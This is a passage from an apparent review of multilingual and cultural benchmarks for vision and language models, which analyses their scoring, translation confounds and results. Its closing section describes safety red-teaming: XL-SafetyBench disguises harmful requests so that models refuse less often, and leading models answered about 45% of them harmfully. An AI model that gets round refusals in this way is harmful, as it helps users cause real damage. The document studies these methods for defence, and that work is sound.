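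The team asked annotators to use their own photos where possible, since a model may have seen web images in training. Annotators could also use openly licensed web images, for example of celebrities or distant landmarks. There was little sign that web images were easier for models. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 49.7% on web images and 48.8% on personal photos in English, and two of the six open models did slightly better on personal photos. But food has the most personal photos and pop culture the fewest, so the two groups of questions also differ in subject.

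### Scores on CVQA

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in local languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% |
| M-CLIP | 38.0% | 33.7% |

The open models did worse in the local languages than in English. GPT-4o did only 1.1 points worse, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did 1.6 points better, which contradicts Romero and colleagues' statement that all models did worse. Guessing gives 25%, so some open models could barely use the local-language questions. In Mongolian, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.6%, compared with 40% on the same questions in English.

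*MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a later test with long videos, also found an advantage for the local language. It translated each question into five other languages and kept the video the same. Accuracy was usually highest when the question was in the video's language. One possible reason is that a translated question no longer matches the names and words spoken or shown on screen.

LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.5% on VQAv2, a standard English test, but only about 49% on CVQA. Romero and colleagues see this drop as a sign that culturally specific questions are hard. The comparison is weak because LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VQAv2 questions and the two tests differ in format. CVQA also has no American or British questions, so it can't measure how much better a model does on the countries that dominate its training data.

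In another experiment, the team left the answer options out of the prompt, and LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 49.6% to about 30%. The scoring program still chose among the same four answers, picking the one to which the model gave the highest probability, so the model did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Newer models haven't clearly improved on the 2024 results. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.7% on CVQA. The paper compares this with 48.7% for InstructBLIP, but GPT-4o had already reached 75.4%. GPT-4o's prompt named the country, unlike GPT-5's, although this made little difference to the open models. The roughly one quarter of questions that GPT-5 got wrong may require facts that rarely appear in training data, or many of them may be faulty. Native speakers would have to check GPT-5's wrong answers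 to find out.

### Can a model answer without looking?

A model may be able to answer a question about a picture from the words alone. Romero and colleagues told annotators that they could ask "In which month is this celebration held?" but shouldn't name the celebration. If the question mentions the Mama Negra, a festival in Ecuador, a model can recall the month without seeing the photo.

This rule is easy to break. One of the questions that the team's own guidelines present as a good example asks for the name of a monument in Quito. Anyone who knows that the Virgin of El Panecillo stands in Quito can choose the right answer without looking at the picture.

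Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, screened the questions in PoVisLE, their benchmark of Polish language and culture, by giving them to models without the images. They rewrote or removed the questions that the models could still answer.

They also gave 11 models the image and the answer options without the question. If a photo shows a church and only one of the options is a church, a model can pick the right answer without the question. The team reviewed every item that at least 7 of the 11 models (more than about 60%) got right. If the models guessed independently among four options, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so the check rarely flags a question by chance.

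*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes the weaker safeguard of writing wrong options that are plausible on their own. As the paper acknowledges, this discourages guessing without the image but doesn't rule it out.

### Signs, faces and stereotypes

Text in a photo can also give away the answer. A model can name a dish without recognizing it if a menu board in the photo shows the name. Romero and colleagues told annotators to blur or crop out such text.

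Text in an image can also make a question harder. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) measured this by translating the text inside images while keeping the questions in English. All 25 models did worse on the translated images. The loss was about 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 17.8 for Chart-R1. Some of the loss may come from translation mistakes or from the way the new text looks. A question about a photo of a Bengali shop sign can therefore test a model's ability to read Bengali as much as its knowledge of Bengal.

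Pictures also need privacy and copyright checks. CVQA's annotators had to hide license plates, home addresses, and all faces except those of public figures and fictional characters. The team also deleted the data that cameras store with a photo, such as its location. Contributors who supplied their own photos decided whether to allow commercial use or only research use, and web images kept their original licenses.

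Stereotypes are harder to check for in pictures. Romero and colleagues told annotators to avoid images that perpetuate them, but someone also has to check the collection as a whole. Every photo in a Kenyan set could be accurate, and the set would still mislead if it showed only herders and wildlife.

Kołos and colleagues tried to limit this kind of bias when choosing images. Annotators first picked their own images, which may favor what they like or where they live. In a second round, the team assigned them images from Polish categories on Wikimedia Commons, a free image library. Two people wrote most of the questions, and 12 others, chosen partly to represent different regions of Poland, wrote a smaller share.

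### Recognizing a thing and knowing about it

A model can fail a question about a picture because it doesn't recognize what the picture shows or because it doesn't know the fact needed to answer. *MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by asking the same question in several forms. The benchmark has 27,000 questions in ten languages about eight Asian countries.

In one question, a model sees a photo of West Lake in the Chinese city of Hangzhou and must choose a delicacy from the city where the lake is. The text version has the same answer options but names West Lake, so the model doesn't have to recognize it. In a third version, the model hears the question.

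The 14 models generally did best with text, worse with images and worst with speech. Hypothetically, a model that recognizes the lake in 80% of photos and knows the dish 90% of the time would get about 90% right in text but only 72% (0.8 × 0.9) with photos, ignoring guesses. A developer who saw only the 72% might add text about Chinese food to the training data, when photos of Chinese places would help more.

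*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that models scored lower on factual questions when they had to identify the subject from an image. The drop ranged from about 8 to 28 points and was largest for GPT-5.2. Larger models improved mainly on text. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored about 29 points higher than the 4-billion version at describing cultural concepts, but only 11 points higher at recognizing them in images. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the gains were 21 points for describing and less than 2 for recognizing.

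Speech can also contain a clue that isn't in the text. Zheng and colleagues recorded or generated the English questions in neutral and local accents. With local accents, a Qwen model did better on the questions for six of the countries, and a Gemini model did better on those for five. The team suggests that the accent gives the model a clue about which culture the question concerns. If so, part of the gain comes from that clue and not from better knowledge of the country.

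### Covering more languages, or one country in depth

ALM-bench covers many more languages than CVQA, with 22,763 questions in 100 languages from 73 countries, or about 228 questions per language. Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) report in *TowerVision* that their open 9-billion-parameter model scored 85.2% on it, slightly above its 83.6% in English. But the 85.2% covers only 23 languages, most of them European and none of them African, so it is little evidence of how the model performs in the languages for which a 100-language test is most useful.

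Other benchmarks extend the exam method and the local approach to new material. *Kaleidoscope* has 20,911 exam questions on 14 subjects, originally written in 18 languages. ViMUL-Bench, which Viveiros and colleagues also used, tests models in 14 languages on videos about festivals, customs and food.

WorldCuisines covers only food, with more than a million questions about dishes from 189 countries. Irawan and colleagues report that GPT-5 identified 92.7% of dishes and chose the right country 78.4% of the time. The best earlier scores, by GPT-4o, were 88.4% and 66.5%. Choosing the country may be harder because neighboring countries often share a dish, so more than one answer can be defensible.

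*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that contain a false assumption. In an invented example, a model is given a photo of the Charminar, a monument in Hyderabad, and asked what year workers moved it there from Delhi. The model should answer that nobody moved it. A model that only recognizes the building may accept the false assumption and make up a year.

Questions with false assumptions were much harder than the rest. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% of the multiple-choice questions right but averaged only 5.79 out of 10 on the false-assumption questions. GPT-4o scored 90% and 2.95, and some small models scored close to zero on the false-assumption questions. In Telugu, Gemini averaged only 2.73 on them.

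Gemini may have had an advantage, because Faraz and colleagues used Gemini models to draft the questions before people corrected them, and models draft questions from what they have already learned. This advantage wouldn't easily explain why Gemini scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on false assumptions, but it makes the benchmark less reliable for judging which company's model is best at questions about India.

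The benchmark includes English and ten Indian languages, and the team tried to cover every state. Volunteers contributed only 615 usable photos of their own, which left gaps in some regions and topics. Cultural experts therefore looked for about 100 openly licensed images per state or territory and added 3,502.

In *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) test how well models handle dialects of one language. Their benchmark, BanglaVerse, has 1,152 images with questions and captions in standard Bangla, five regional dialects of Bangladesh, English, Hindi and Urdu. Models did worse in the dialects than in standard Bangla, especially when writing captions. The team concludes that testing only standard Bangla overstates what models can do.

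Part of that drop may come from the test itself. A small language model that the team had trained on dialect translations wrote all the dialect versions. People checked 90 items in each dialect and language, or 810 of about 31,000, and rated 92.6% of them flawless. Only one native speaker checked each dialect. In the caption task, the reference captions are also machine-written, so a model that writes better Sylheti than the reference could lose points for it. A set of captions by Sylheti speakers would show how much this affects scores.

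PoVisLE covers only Poland, with 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. Almost 29% of the images come from the annotators' private collections. The annotators wrote the questions without templates. Topics include idioms, regional words and spelling, as well as food and history.

The best of 16 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, scored 71.45%. This isn't comparable with 71% on CVQA, because Kołos and colleagues score strictly. They ask each four-option multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and the model must be right every time. Guessing would succeed 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, of the time. But more than a third of the test questions are yes/no questions, and guessing on those alone would give a score of about 18%.

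Answers to open questions must also have correct spelling and, where it matters, correct capitalization. For example, *Powstanie warszawskie* (the Warsaw Uprising) is marked wrong if the second word is capitalized. That is reasonable in a test of Polish, but a model can lose the point even when its answer names the right event.

*PUMA* (2026), another Polish benchmark, gives results for newer commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.2%, Claude Fable 5 78.0% and Grok 4.3 51.8%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B averaged 37.3%. It scored 66% at reading text in documents but only 24% on images about history and culture, so reading Polish was not its main problem.

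### Manners and jokes

Most of these tests are about objects, such as dishes, buildings and clothes. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge behavior in an image. In one example, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish, which can offend because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A second image shows the same gift with three fish, which has no special meaning.

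The benchmark has 3,272 such pairs from 16 countries. A model sees one image at a time, with the country's name, and must decide whether the behavior is culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both images correctly. The two images always have different labels, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero. Random guessing would get one pair in nine, or 11%.

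The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, judged both images correctly in 25.3% of pairs. If its mistakes on the two images were unrelated, it would have judged about half of single images correctly, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Yerukola and colleagues then replaced the images with written descriptions. Gemini's score rose to 40.8%, and GPT-5.2's doubled from 22.7% to 45.3%. They conclude that reasoning about norms is the main difficulty, because models still failed most pairs even without images. But for GPT-5.2, interpreting the image was also a large part of the difficulty. A description such as "a plate with four fish" also singles out the relevant detail, which makes the judgment itself easier.

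Only 7.2% of the pairs come from real photos. Image generators produced the rest, because photos of people breaking a specific rule are hard to find. Three people from the relevant country checked each candidate pair, and about 39% passed. The check probably removed many images with the wrong clothes or gestures. But only two of the three had to agree on an image's label, so a typical local person would get some pairs wrong too, and 100% isn't a realistic target.

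Jokes require a model to combine several pieces of local knowledge. *MemeBench* (2026) tests 26 models on 1,253 memes that depend on a particular culture. A model succeeded on a meme only if its interpretation covered four elements and two judges both accepted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 60.3% of the memes, GPT-5.6 Sol on 40.9% and Claude Opus 5 on 38.3%.

Gemini's score rises to 73.5% when an answer needs to get only three of the four elements right. If its mistakes on them were unrelated, its score would have risen to about 93%. The much smaller rise means that Gemini usually either gets the joke or misses several parts of it.

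Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between seeing and interpreting art. Their benchmark, *VULCA-Bench*, contains 7,410 pairs of an artwork and an expert critique from eight cultural traditions. In their pilot tests, models were better at describing an image and its technique than at explaining its cultural meaning.

### A flag in the corner

In most test photos, the background fits the subject. A plate of Indonesian food may sit on an Indonesian tablecloth, so a model can get the country right without recognizing the food. Irawan and colleagues tested this with images of 243 dishes, traditional clothes and musical instruments. They asked models to name each item and its country of origin, then pasted a small flag or landmark from another country into a corner as a misleading clue.

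The table shows how often four models named the right country with no flag, a distant country's flag and a nearby country's flag. The last column gives the share of all answers that named the nearby country, calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | No flag | Distant country's flag | Nearby country's flag | Answers naming the nearby country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 38% |
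| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 87% |

A flag that made no sense, such as a Brazilian flag beside an Asian dish, had little effect on GPT-5 and Gemini, but their answers often matched a plausible one. Some of these answers are understandable, because neighboring countries share many dishes and a flag in an ordinary photo is evidence of where something is from. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have relied mostly on the flag, not the item. Pasted landmarks had much less effect than flags.

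In a second version, an image generator placed the food or clothing in a scene with the misleading flag or landmark. Scores fell by an average of 17.3 points, compared with 8.4 for the pasted clues. Irawan and colleagues conclude that clues in a natural scene are more misleading, but the generator may also have changed the item itself.

GPT-5's results suggest that this matters. At its highest setting, it named the right country for 65.9% of items with a distant country's landmark pasted in, almost the same as with no clue. Its score fell to 49.8% when the generator added the landmark. The team rated the realism of a sample of the generated images at 4.49 out of 5, but a realistic image can still show the wrong food. Testing the same items in generated scenes with no flag or landmark would show how much of the loss comes from the generator.

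The team also tried telling models to judge the object itself and ignore its surroundings. This helped in several cases but not reliably, and in one case it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

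## Where do current models still fall short?

Some closed models now average over 90% on both the translated and the local questions in Global PIQA. Native speakers agreed with the answer key on about 95% of the local questions they checked, so the best models have little room to improve on average. Their remaining weaknesses are in particular languages and in questions that require more detailed local knowledge than Global PIQA does.

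The scores below don't cover the newest models. *Global PIQA* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Newer models probably do better on all of these tests.

### Languages in which models may only be guessing

On Global PIQA's translated questions, the best closed model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The strongest open-weight model tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in Sub-Saharan African languages. Correcting for guessing among the four options lowers these averages to about 84% and 47% and widens the gap from 28 points to 37.

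The correction can also reverse a comparison between the two parts. Gemma averages 84.9% on the local questions, which have only two options, and 82.4% on the translated ones, but its corrected scores are about 70% and 77%. The corrected scores are still only roughly comparable, because the local questions vary in difficulty and the two parts cover slightly different sets of languages.

The table shows the best score by any model in some of the weakest languages, with the score corrected for guessing in parentheses.

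| Language | Main country | Translated questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | Nigeria | 33% (11%) | 65% (30%) |
| Idoma | Nigeria | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Urhobo | Nigeria | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Lingala | DR Congo | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Zarma | Niger | – | 79% (58%) |
| Sundanese | Indonesia | – | 70% (40%) |
| Meitei Manipuri | India | – | 63% (26%) |
| Burushaski | Pakistan | – | 59% (18%) |

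Picking the best of many models inflates these scores. If 20 models guessed at random on the 101 translated questions in Ekpeye, they would average 25%, but the luckiest would typically get about 33%, the same as the best real score. That score is therefore no evidence that any model understood the questions. The 59% on local questions in Burushaski is also about what the luckiest of 20 models would get by guessing on two-option questions.

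Sundanese is a different case because tens of millions of people speak it. Some of the missing 30 points may come from faulty questions, like the reversed answers the organizers found in two other datasets. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the models would require answers from Sundanese speakers who didn't write the questions.

The results are weaker evidence about open-weight models in general, because those tested have at most 120 billion parameters and larger ones exist, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

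### CulturALL: using local knowledge in a situation

*CulturALL* has 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. Each question describes a situation and asks for a short answer. In one Chinese example, a model has to work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and use this to give suitable advice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search got the best score, 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). Qwen3-235B scored 23.7%. These models are from 2025, so 44.5% isn't a good estimate of what a model can do now.

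The scores are also low by design, as on MultiNRC. The team tested each draft question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. If at least two answered correctly, an annotator tried to make the question harder, for example by replacing a famous place with an obscure one. After the main test, the team removed every question that all 15 model configurations had answered correctly.

Some of the questions may also not be very local. The volunteers who covered Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese people who had learned them as students or adults, rather than native speakers. The project had 15 annotators for 51 regions. GPT-4o drafted some of the questions from posts about each country that the team found by searching in Chinese on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, so a question about Spain could start from a Chinese tourist's post. Reviewers rejected 16.9% of the drafts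 and revised another 8.1%, but a reviewer who has never lived in a country can easily miss a mistake about it.

### MSQA: recalling a fact without options

For *MSQA*, native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources such as French legal records, Korean dictionaries and regional forums. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products, and each has one short answer that shouldn't change over time. The team ran each of 21 models on the test five times.

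Models can decline to answer, so the main score combines two percentages. C is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and A is the share of its attempted answers that are correct:

F = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 39.5% of all questions and 64.5% of those it attempted, for an F-score of 49.0. The last column of the table subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and is not from the paper.

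| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | F | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 68.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 55.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 52.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 3.4% | 46.6% | 50.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 49.0 | 17.8 |

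Claude Opus 4.7 ranks seventh of 21 models by F, but it gave the fewest wrong answers. It moves up to second if a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds. For someone asking about a funeral custom, "I don't know" may well be better than a confident wrong answer.

The same habit probably explains its strange results in some languages. It got an F of only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 got 43.9 and 51.0. The newer model more likely declined to answer most of these questions than lost so much knowledge of China and Thailand, though the paper treats the drop as a collapse in cultural coverage.

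There are two reasons to be careful with Gemini's large lead. First, Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether answers were correct. This seems to have mattered little, since it agreed with people on 98% of 600 answers and did no worse on its own answers. Second, the team used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao to find questions that were too easy, which annotators could then revise or replace. This may have lowered the scores of related models, but it can't fully explain Gemini's lead, because Claude and Qwen weren't part of this step and also trail far behind.

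According to the paper, models do best on cultures that are well represented in their training data, a pattern it calls a "Locality Effect" (distinct from the MultiLoKo measure of the same name). The scores by language don't show this clearly. Gemini scored 71.0 in Thai but only 56.8 in Chinese and 52.8 in Japanese, although far more text is available in Chinese and Japanese. However, the Thai questions were easier.

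Comparing models on the same questions works better. One version of Doubao scored 55.7 in Chinese and 30.9 in Thai, while GPT-5.5 scored 44.5 and 58.5. The training data chosen by ByteDance, the Chinese company that makes Doubao, is a more natural explanation than its role in building the test, which wouldn't easily explain why its own model does so badly in Thai.

Users may not notice when a model lacks local knowledge. When asked how sure they were, most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. The size of the problem is less certain for Gemini, the best model. The paper reports an average gap of 39 points between its confidence and accuracy, but a model that is right 68% of the time, as Gemini was in the main test, can be overconfident by at most 32 points on average. Gemini must have been less accurate in this experiment, or underconfident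 on some questions.

### GaoYao: does general skill carry over to culture?

*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines existing tests with new ones to compare 23 models across 26 languages. It sorts the tests into three layers. The general layer covers skills such as mathematics, reading and translation. The cross-cultural layer covers things that many cultures share but treat differently, such as food and festivals, and the monocultural layer covers things specific to one culture.

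General skill did not carry over fully, as the models ranked differently on the general, cross-cultural and monocultural layers. The general ranking had a correlation of .74 with the cross-cultural ranking and .61 with the monocultural one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the general and cross-cultural layers but eighth on the monocultural one. Qwen3-235B rose from ninth on the general layer to first on the monocultural one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 15th to fourth.

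Liu and colleagues conclude that general fluency doesn't guarantee deeper cultural knowledge. That's plausible, but the monocultural layer covers only Chinese and Spanish, so Chinese companies' models may have done well because they are strong on questions about China. Typical scores on that layer were also around 90%, so small score differences could move a model several places in the ranking.

The main new cultural test is SuperBLEnD, which extends BLEnD's everyday questions from 16 cultures to 34. For each new culture, three native speakers answered the questions. SuperBLEnD also adds new wrong options and uses a language model to reword the questions in more complicated English.

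These changes lowered scores on the 16 original cultures from 78.1% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 78.5% to 70.4% for GPT-5 and from 72.6% to 68.1% for Qwen3-235B. Liu and colleagues say the changes removed shortcuts that had let the small Qwen model beat the large one. But the small model's score may also have dropped because the English was more complicated. Testing the new options and the new wording separately would show which caused the drop.

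As on other benchmarks, models score highest on GaoYao in Western European languages and much lower in South Asian and African languages. Many of GaoYao's general tests are translations, so translation errors may account for part of this gap.

### Is the problem language or knowledge?

A model can get a Swahili question about Kenya wrong because its Swahili is weak or because it lacks facts about Kenya. The difference matters to developers because more Swahili text of any kind might fix the first problem, while the second requires text about Kenya. Researchers usually try to tell the two causes apart by asking the same questions in English, but this has given conflicting results.

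When *CulturALL* translated its questions into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 44.5% to 36.4%. In a similar experiment with *MSQA*, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. That improvement is surprising because an audit found English sources that directly supported the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

The CulturALL drop may come mostly from web search rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Gemini had search turned on, so asking a question in English probably also changed which web pages it retrieved. Losing the whole benefit of search would account for 6.6 of the 8.1 points.

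### The Masked Advantage

*The Masked Advantage* tries to separate language ability from access to local knowledge by testing 79 models on culture-agnostic and culture-specific questions, each asked in English and in one of 13 local languages. On culture-agnostic questions, a performance gap between the two languages should reflect only how well the model handles each one. On culture-specific questions, the gap should also reflect whether the model recalls local knowledge more easily in the local language. Subtracting the first gap from the second should isolate this effect.

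The study fits a simple model from educational testing to the answers:

chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. Each question has one difficulty, which is the same in both languages. Each model gets four abilities, one for each kind of question in each language. The study then calculates three differences:

GlobalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-agnostic questions

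LocalGap = local-language ability − English ability, on culture-specific questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive. At that average, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English has about a 51% chance in the local language. The LocalGap averaged close to zero. It was clearly positive in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), and mostly negative or near zero elsewhere.

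The KnowledgeGap therefore averaged about +0.75 and was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The study concludes that models usually find local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides this advantage. In the closed models, which handle other languages best, the advantage was mostly visible without any subtraction.

### Translation could produce the same result

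The study assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, which could bias its results. The culture-agnostic questions, which come from Global MMLU, were translated from English into the local language, while the culture-specific ones were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the culture-agnostic questions and the English score on the culture-specific ones.

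Call the model's real difference in language ability p, the real advantage of the local language for local knowledge k, and the loss from translation t. Then:

GlobalGap = p − t

LocalGap = p + k + t

KnowledgeGap = k + 2t

Even if k is zero, a translation loss of 0.375 would produce the whole KnowledgeGap of 0.75. A loss of that size would take about nine points off a score of 60%. Estimates by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues for machine-translated European tests imply a loss of about 4.3 points, which would explain a little under half of the gap.

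The real loss could be smaller or larger. The study kept only the English translations that native speakers rated as good, but even a good translator may have to replace a local term with a vague description, which makes the question harder. English structure left over in the translated Global MMLU questions may instead make them easier. The same uncertainty applies to the mother tongue effect in MultiLoKo, which also compares original questions with translations.

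Comparing models from different countries gives stronger evidence, because they all answered the same translations. On Chinese questions, the KnowledgeGap was +1.44 for six Chinese models and +0.74 for the others. In Arabic, it was +1.25 for two models from the United Arab Emirates and +0.65 for the rest. In French, it was +1.05 for three French models and +0.75 for the rest. A translation loss shared equally by every model can't explain these differences. Training on local text probably makes local knowledge easier to use in the local language, though the groups are small.

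### Older models knew more in English

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark, XNationQA, has 49,280 multiple-choice questions about nine countries in seven languages. The questions cover when wars started, when leaders were born, and where national parks and UNESCO heritage sites are.

The eight main models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral, usually did best in English, often even on questions about a country where people mainly speak another language. Averaged over all nine countries, GPT-4 placed national parks correctly 97% of the time in English and 60% in Chinese.

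The models had learned many of the facts. Mixtral scored 93% on heritage sites in English but 20% in Hindi, below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 7B scored 4% in Hindi. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which is a problem with language or format rather than knowledge.

Tanwar and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the same facts in every language. Of the heritage sites that GPT-4 could locate in at least one language, it could locate 63% in all seven. For Mixtral the figure was only 2%, but it rose to 72% when counting only English, German, Spanish and Russian. Mixtral evidently stored many facts that it couldn't retrieve in Hindi, Japanese or Chinese.

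Tanwar and colleagues and *The Masked Advantage* test different types of fact, which may explain much of their disagreement. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so English training data would include most of these facts. They then translated the questions with Google Translate and GPT-4, which may have made them harder in every language except English. The local exam questions in *The Masked Advantage* are less likely to have answers in English sources, and they were translated into English, so the translation loss affects the English versions.

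The raw results conflict less than the conclusions do. *The Masked Advantage* also found that, outside Chinese and French, most models did no better on cultural questions in the local language than in English. Its claim of a local-language advantage mostly depends on the subtraction. The two papers also tested different models. XNationQA's are mainly from 2023 and 2024, and their weak Hindi or Chinese could easily have outweighed any advantage of asking in the local language.

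### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could remove most of the translation problem by translating both kinds of question in the same direction. Korean exams contain many physics and mathematics questions that need no local knowledge. If a team translated those into English along with the cultural questions, the GlobalGap would become p + t. Subtracting it from the LocalGap would leave only k, if translation harmed both kinds of question equally.

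That condition may not hold, because cultural questions are harder to translate. A team could check by translating Korean questions into English and back, then testing models on the original and retranslated versions. Both versions are in Korean and ask for the same facts, so a lower score on the second would show how much translation had damaged the questions.

Another test is to give the model the missing fact. If a model gets the matatu question wrong in Swahili, the tester could add a Swahili sentence explaining that *mbao* means twenty shillings and ask again. If the model still gets the fare wrong, the problem is its Swahili or its reasoning. If it now answers correctly, it either didn't know the slang or knew it but needed a reminder, and asking it in English what *mbao* means in Nairobi could help tell which.

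Web search is a less controlled version of this test, because the model has to find the fact itself. In *MSQA*, search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model by only four to five points and did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's score. Missing knowledge could still be the main cause, since the search may not have found the right local pages. Researchers could test this by giving the models a page that contains the answer, once in the local language and once in English.

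## Do safety tests need local authors?

A safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous or offensive advice. Most of these tests are in English. *XL-SafetyBench* cites a survey of nearly 300 publications on language model safety, more than 90% of which covered only English.

A translated safety test covers the same dangers as the English original, even though insults, scams and laws differ between countries. In Thailand, for example, *Kalaland* (literally "coconut shell land") mocks Thais as narrow-minded, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A translator working from a list of English insults would not find that word. Good advice also differs between countries, so a model might pass a translated test even if it gives a Swahili speaker in crisis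 an American helpline number that is useless in Nairobi.

Differences between countries' laws can also make a test question invalid. In a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes, Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model had no reason to refuse. A refusal would have made sense in Britain, where the poem is still under copyright.

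### Universal and local harms

Paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, helped build a collection of harmful prompts for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024). They labeled each harm as global, meaning that people everywhere recognize it, or local, meaning that understanding it fully requires knowledge of a culture or its history.

A fake text message from a bank is a universal harm, and the Korean version is the same scam with a Korean bank's name. *Jeonse* fraud is local to Korea, where many tenants pay their landlord a very large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and some landlords take deposits that they can't pay back. A test writer in California would probably not think to include this kind of fraud.

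The distinction isn't sharp, since *jeonse* fraud is still fraud. A model that refuses to help with fraud in general may also refuse to help with *jeonse* fraud, if it recognizes it as fraud.

### XL-SafetyBench: written by models, chosen by local people

*XL-SafetyBench* has 5,500 test cases for ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It pairs each country with one language, such as Hindi for India. In 4,500 cases, someone asks for help with something harmful. The other 1,000 are ordinary requests that contain a cultural mistake.

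The harmful requests cover 50 topics per country. Half of the topics, such as cryptocurrency scams, are the same for every country. For the other half, a language model with web search suggested local topics, and two native speakers per country rated them. Models then drafted requests on each topic and narrowed them to the best four, and the native speakers chose three of those. Finally, a program disguised each request in three ways to make it harder for a model to refuse.

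For the cultural part, the native speakers chose 20 taboos or laws per country from a model's suggestions, then five scenarios for each. In Türkiye, for example, throwing away bread is disrespectful. In the scenarios about this taboo, a user asks for help with something else and mentions in passing that they plan to throw bread away.

Ten of the 20 native speakers were co-authors and ten were freelancers. All had a university degree and at least 15 years in the country. Each country had two reviewers, and either could veto an item that was unnatural or off topic. They agreed on 93–98% of these yes/no decisions, but only moderately on how sensitive a taboo was or how specific a harm was to the country, with a weighted kappa of about .5. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

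So local people acted as editors rather than authors. They could reject a bad suggestion, but the procedure had no step for adding a scam or taboo that the models had missed. Web search reduces this problem, though it won't find things people rarely write about.

Ten leading models did only slightly worse on local topics, giving harmful answers to 45.3% of requests, compared with 44.2% on shared topics. For a single model, chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points. The team argues that the comparison understates the value of local topics, because requests on shared topics also mention local banks and apps. That may be true, but it leaves no evidence that models are worse at refusing local harms. A better argument for including local topics is that a test without *jeonse* fraud can't show whether a model helps with it.

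### Refusing harmful requests and noticing taboos

The table shows results for eight of the ten leading models. "Harmful answers" includes partial help. The last two columns show how often a model pointed out the cultural mistake, first in a short request mostly about that mistake and then in a longer task.

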